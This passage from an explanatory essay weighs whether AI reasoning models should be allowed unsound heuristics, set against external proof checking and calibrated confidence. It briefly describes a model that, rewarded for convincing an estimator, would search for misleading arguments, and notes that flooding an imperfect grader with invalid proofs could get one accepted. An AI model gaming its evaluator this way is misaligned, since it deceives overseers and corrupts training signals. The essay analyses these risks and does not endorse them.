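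Even valid heuristic arguments can push an estimate the wrong way, which is a serious obstacle to using them in training. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and nothing more is known, so the best estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the proof has made the estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues expect that anyone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find some. A model rewarded for convincing an estimator would be carrying out that search.

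### Results and reasons

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI would judge models mainly by what they accomplish. He told Quanta Magazine that the aim is to solve problems that matter and speed up research, and that discussing what models can do is more productive than qualifying each success with an account of how they did it. A strong example for his view is the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics that an OpenAI model solved in a single attempt in May 2026. When the magazine asked whether the proof assistant Lean might have verified the result, Bubeck replied that people don't use Lean when they reason.

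Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, compares reasoning models to AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures. AlphaFold relies on statistical associations that nobody understands, and it seems to work. On this view, researchers could also let reasoning models rely on unsound heuristics and simply verify what they produce.

But the unit distance result counts as an achievement because the model produced a proof. If it had given only the correct answer, mathematicians would have gained just a plausible conjecture. So in pure mathematics, judging a model by its results often means judging its derivations. Bubeck's argument is more useful against the view that a model's private reasoning trace must be readable or resemble human thought.

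Mitchell wants systems to reach the right answer for the right reason, because this lets people trust them, including in fields where people can't verify the answers. How a system reached one answer is evidence about whether its later answers will be right. A model that calls 13 prime because it passes the Fermat test to base 2 will also call 341 prime, although 341 is 11 × 31.

A skeptic could answer that track records provide the same evidence with less effort. AlphaFold's users, for example, trust it because its predictions have held up. This works as long as new cases resemble the old ones, but Mitchell is concerned about cases that do not.

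Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, wants a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls this reasoning. His standard applies to the procedure, not the explanation, so a model could meet it by writing a correct program and running it. The standard is hard for a model working alone to meet, as the failures on the Tower of Hanoi showed. It is also incomplete, because many proofs require an idea that no known algorithm supplies.

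### Rules that fail when they matter

Scott Alexander's essay "Heuristics That Almost Always Work" describes rules that are almost always right but have almost no value. In one story, a security guard hears noises at night, always finds that it was the wind, and stops checking. He is right 99.9 percent of the time, but he would also ignore a robber, so a rock labeled "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" would do just as well. In another story, a doctor tells every patient to take two aspirin and is almost always right, but misses the few who have cancer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the essay at length in *Rock is Strong* and then answers it.

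Accuracy is a poor measure of a guard who ignores every noise. Suppose that one noise in 1,000 is a robber. That guard is right 99.9 percent of the time. A careful guard who raises a false alarm at 1 percent of the harmless noises and catches nine robbers in ten is right only 99.0 percent of the time. But if a missed robbery does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, ignoring every noise leads to about nine times as much harm as the careful guard's mistakes. A training reward that counted only correct verdicts would still favor ignoring every noise.

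Mowshowitz replies that a guard who relies on the rule differs from a rock because he will still react to a shout or the sound of things being smashed. The rule also saves him from investigating every gust of wind. Mowshowitz then considers the doctor, who sees about 160,000 patients over 40 years. If she misses three fatal cancers, and two of those deaths were preventable, that is one avoidable death per 80,000 patients. He weighs this against the unnecessary tests and treatments that her other patients were spared.

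The reply works when exceptions are easy to notice. A guard can hear the difference between breaking glass and the wind, but nothing about 341 shows someone running the Fermat test that it is an exception. The irrelevant statements in the altered word problems were easy to see, yet the 2024 models still often used the numbers in them. A model that recognized most unusual problems could rely on a heuristic for the others, making it more like Mowshowitz's guard than Alexander's.

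### Free search followed by a check

If developers can test a model's answer, they can let the model find it by any method, whether guessing or deriving, and hold only the answer to the required standard. Pólya described mathematicians working this way.

In the invented example, suppose that a conclusive check costs 1 unit. It accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one, and the model attempts a derivation after each rejection. With 5 percent unusual problems, the heuristic is wrong 2.95 percent of the time, so the expected cost is

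1 + 0.0295 × 25 = 1.74,

compared with 25 for always deriving and 29.5 for never checking. The figure assumes that the derivation still fails only 2 percent of the time on problems that defeated the heuristic. If it failed on 20 percent of them, the cost would rise to about 7, which is still much less than either alternative.

Many mathematical answers are easy to check without examining a proof. For example, anyone can multiply six primes to see whether they give a particular 32-digit number. However, if a problem asks how many pairs of numbers satisfy an equation, substituting one pair shows that it works but not that it is the only one, so the check has to examine a proof.

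Subbarao Kambhampati, the Arizona State University researcher who co-wrote the studies of mazes and corrupted traces, argues for external checking. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) recommend basing trust in a solution on whether the user or a third party has verified it, and never on how convincing the trace looks. They describe systems in which a language model proposes candidates and an external program tests them, returning any error messages to the model for another attempt. They prefer the testing program to be sound, and regard having language models verify their own output as a known problem.

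Their position also implies that the trace need not be valid. They argue that if intermediate text exists only to help the model, developers could optimize it purely for accuracy, even if it stopped looking like language. They cite DeepSeek's decision to retrain its model to stop mixing English and Chinese in its traces. They say accuracy fell and nobody measured any gain in validity.

There are two good reasons to hesitate before allowing unsound reasoning. First, some researchers have publicly asked developers to keep traces readable so that people can monitor models, an appeal that Kambhampati and colleagues consider ironic. Second, when a user has asked for a proof, the derivation is the solution, so verifying it means checking every step. The proposal to allow unsound heuristics is most convincing if it applies only to the private search and the submitted argument must still meet the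 usual standard.

The check also has to be sound, or close to it, if the search is long. A grader that missed half of all wrong answers would still be useful in the invented example, where it would bring the cost down to about 16, ignoring false alarms. But suppose a grader wrongly accepts 1 percent of invalid proofs, and a system submits 100 of them for a problem it can't solve. If the grader's errors are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that it accepts at least one. A sound checker would reject every invalid proof, however many the system submitted.

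### What a proof checker establishes

Two proofs from 2026 show how much search with a sound checker can achieve in mathematics. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. In November, a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits the advantage of quantum computers on certain problems. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers it is named after, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have read and understood it.

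The validity of these proofs does not depend on how the agents found them. The agents may have extended patterns from a few cases, half-remembered old papers or tried thousands of bad ideas. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that the best systems work so well partly because they use conventional software of this kind, and gave the example of AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that uses Lean. He is more interested in explaining how models work when they can rely only on their own traces.

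A checker certifies the formal statement it receives, which may not be the one people had in mind. Suppose someone wants to formalize the claim that there are infinitely many twin primes. The correct version is that for every N there is a number p larger than N such that p is prime and p + 2 is prime. If the translator writes "or" instead of "and", the statement follows from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. The checker will then accept a short, valid proof that doesn't show there are infinitely many twin primes.

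Real differences between statements can be just as small on the page. The September result on Navier–Stokes allows an outside force. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof, also in computer-checkable form, of a similar result with no outside force. A proof checker can't determine which theorem a reader needs, so a person has to read the definitions and the statement, although this usually takes far less work than reading the proof.

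In many subjects, no program can check whether an argument is sound. A program can confirm that the numbers in a bridge design add up, but not that the engineer chose the right loads. No formal proof settles a medical diagnosis, a legal argument or a forecast. A patient's later test results may show whether a diagnosis was right, but by then the treatment may have done harm. In these fields, a person or another model has to check the reasoning, and either can accept a bad argument.

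### Saying when an answer is a guess

When no conclusive check exists, a model could use heuristics as long as it said so and stated how sure it was. This would satisfy much of what people want from sound reasoning, since readers would not mistake a labeled guess for a proof. Epoch AI's mathematicians would presumably have objected less to o3-mini-high's unproved conjecture if the model had labeled it as a conjecture.

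The invented example shows what such labels are worth. A derivation costs 25 on average, so a user should accept the heuristic's answer only if the chance of error is below 2.5 percent. Suppose the model always says that it is 97 percent sure. With 5 percent unusual problems, that is almost exactly right on average, but the user has to request a derivation every time and pays 25. If the model instead says "99 percent" on usual problems and "60 percent" on unusual ones, the user requests a derivation only for the latter and pays

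0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 25 = 10.75.

Both models are calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right, but only the model that distinguishes usual from unusual problems saves the user money. If it misclassified half of the unusual problems as usual, the cost would rise to about 20.

Training can reward a model for stating its confidence accurately, for example by using the Brier score. This method counts a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, then penalizes the model by the square of the difference between that number and its stated confidence. If an answer has a 60 percent chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.24 for claiming 60 percent and 0.38 for claiming 97 percent. Stating the true probability always gives the lowest expected penalty. An ordinary outcome reward gives both claims the same score because it only checks whether the answer is correct.

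Some evidence suggests that current models can label their guesses. In MathArena's tests, GPT-6.1 Sol labeled as a guess every numerical answer it got wrong. But when Ren and colleagues let models abstain, the answers the models still gave were only slightly more accurate, so letting a model decline to answer does not by itself make it good at recognizing its errors.

The form of the disclosure also matters. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw answers they could not verify, either alone or with the model's reasoning trace or a summary of it. The added text made people trust both correct and incorrect answers more, and they accepted more wrong ones. A long explanation of the model's guess could therefore undo the effect of the warning. Stating a probability and listing the unproved steps would impress users less.

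A stated probability can also leave out the most serious risk. The argument about consecutive primes assigned a probability of 1 to a false conclusion because its author had not noticed that one of the numbers must be even. A model's confidence has the same weakness if it comes from experience with problems that lacked the feature causing the errors. If the share of unusual problems in the invented example rose from 5 to 20 percent, the heuristic's error rate would rise from about 3 to 8.8 percent, but a model that had learned to report 97 percent confidence would continue to report it.
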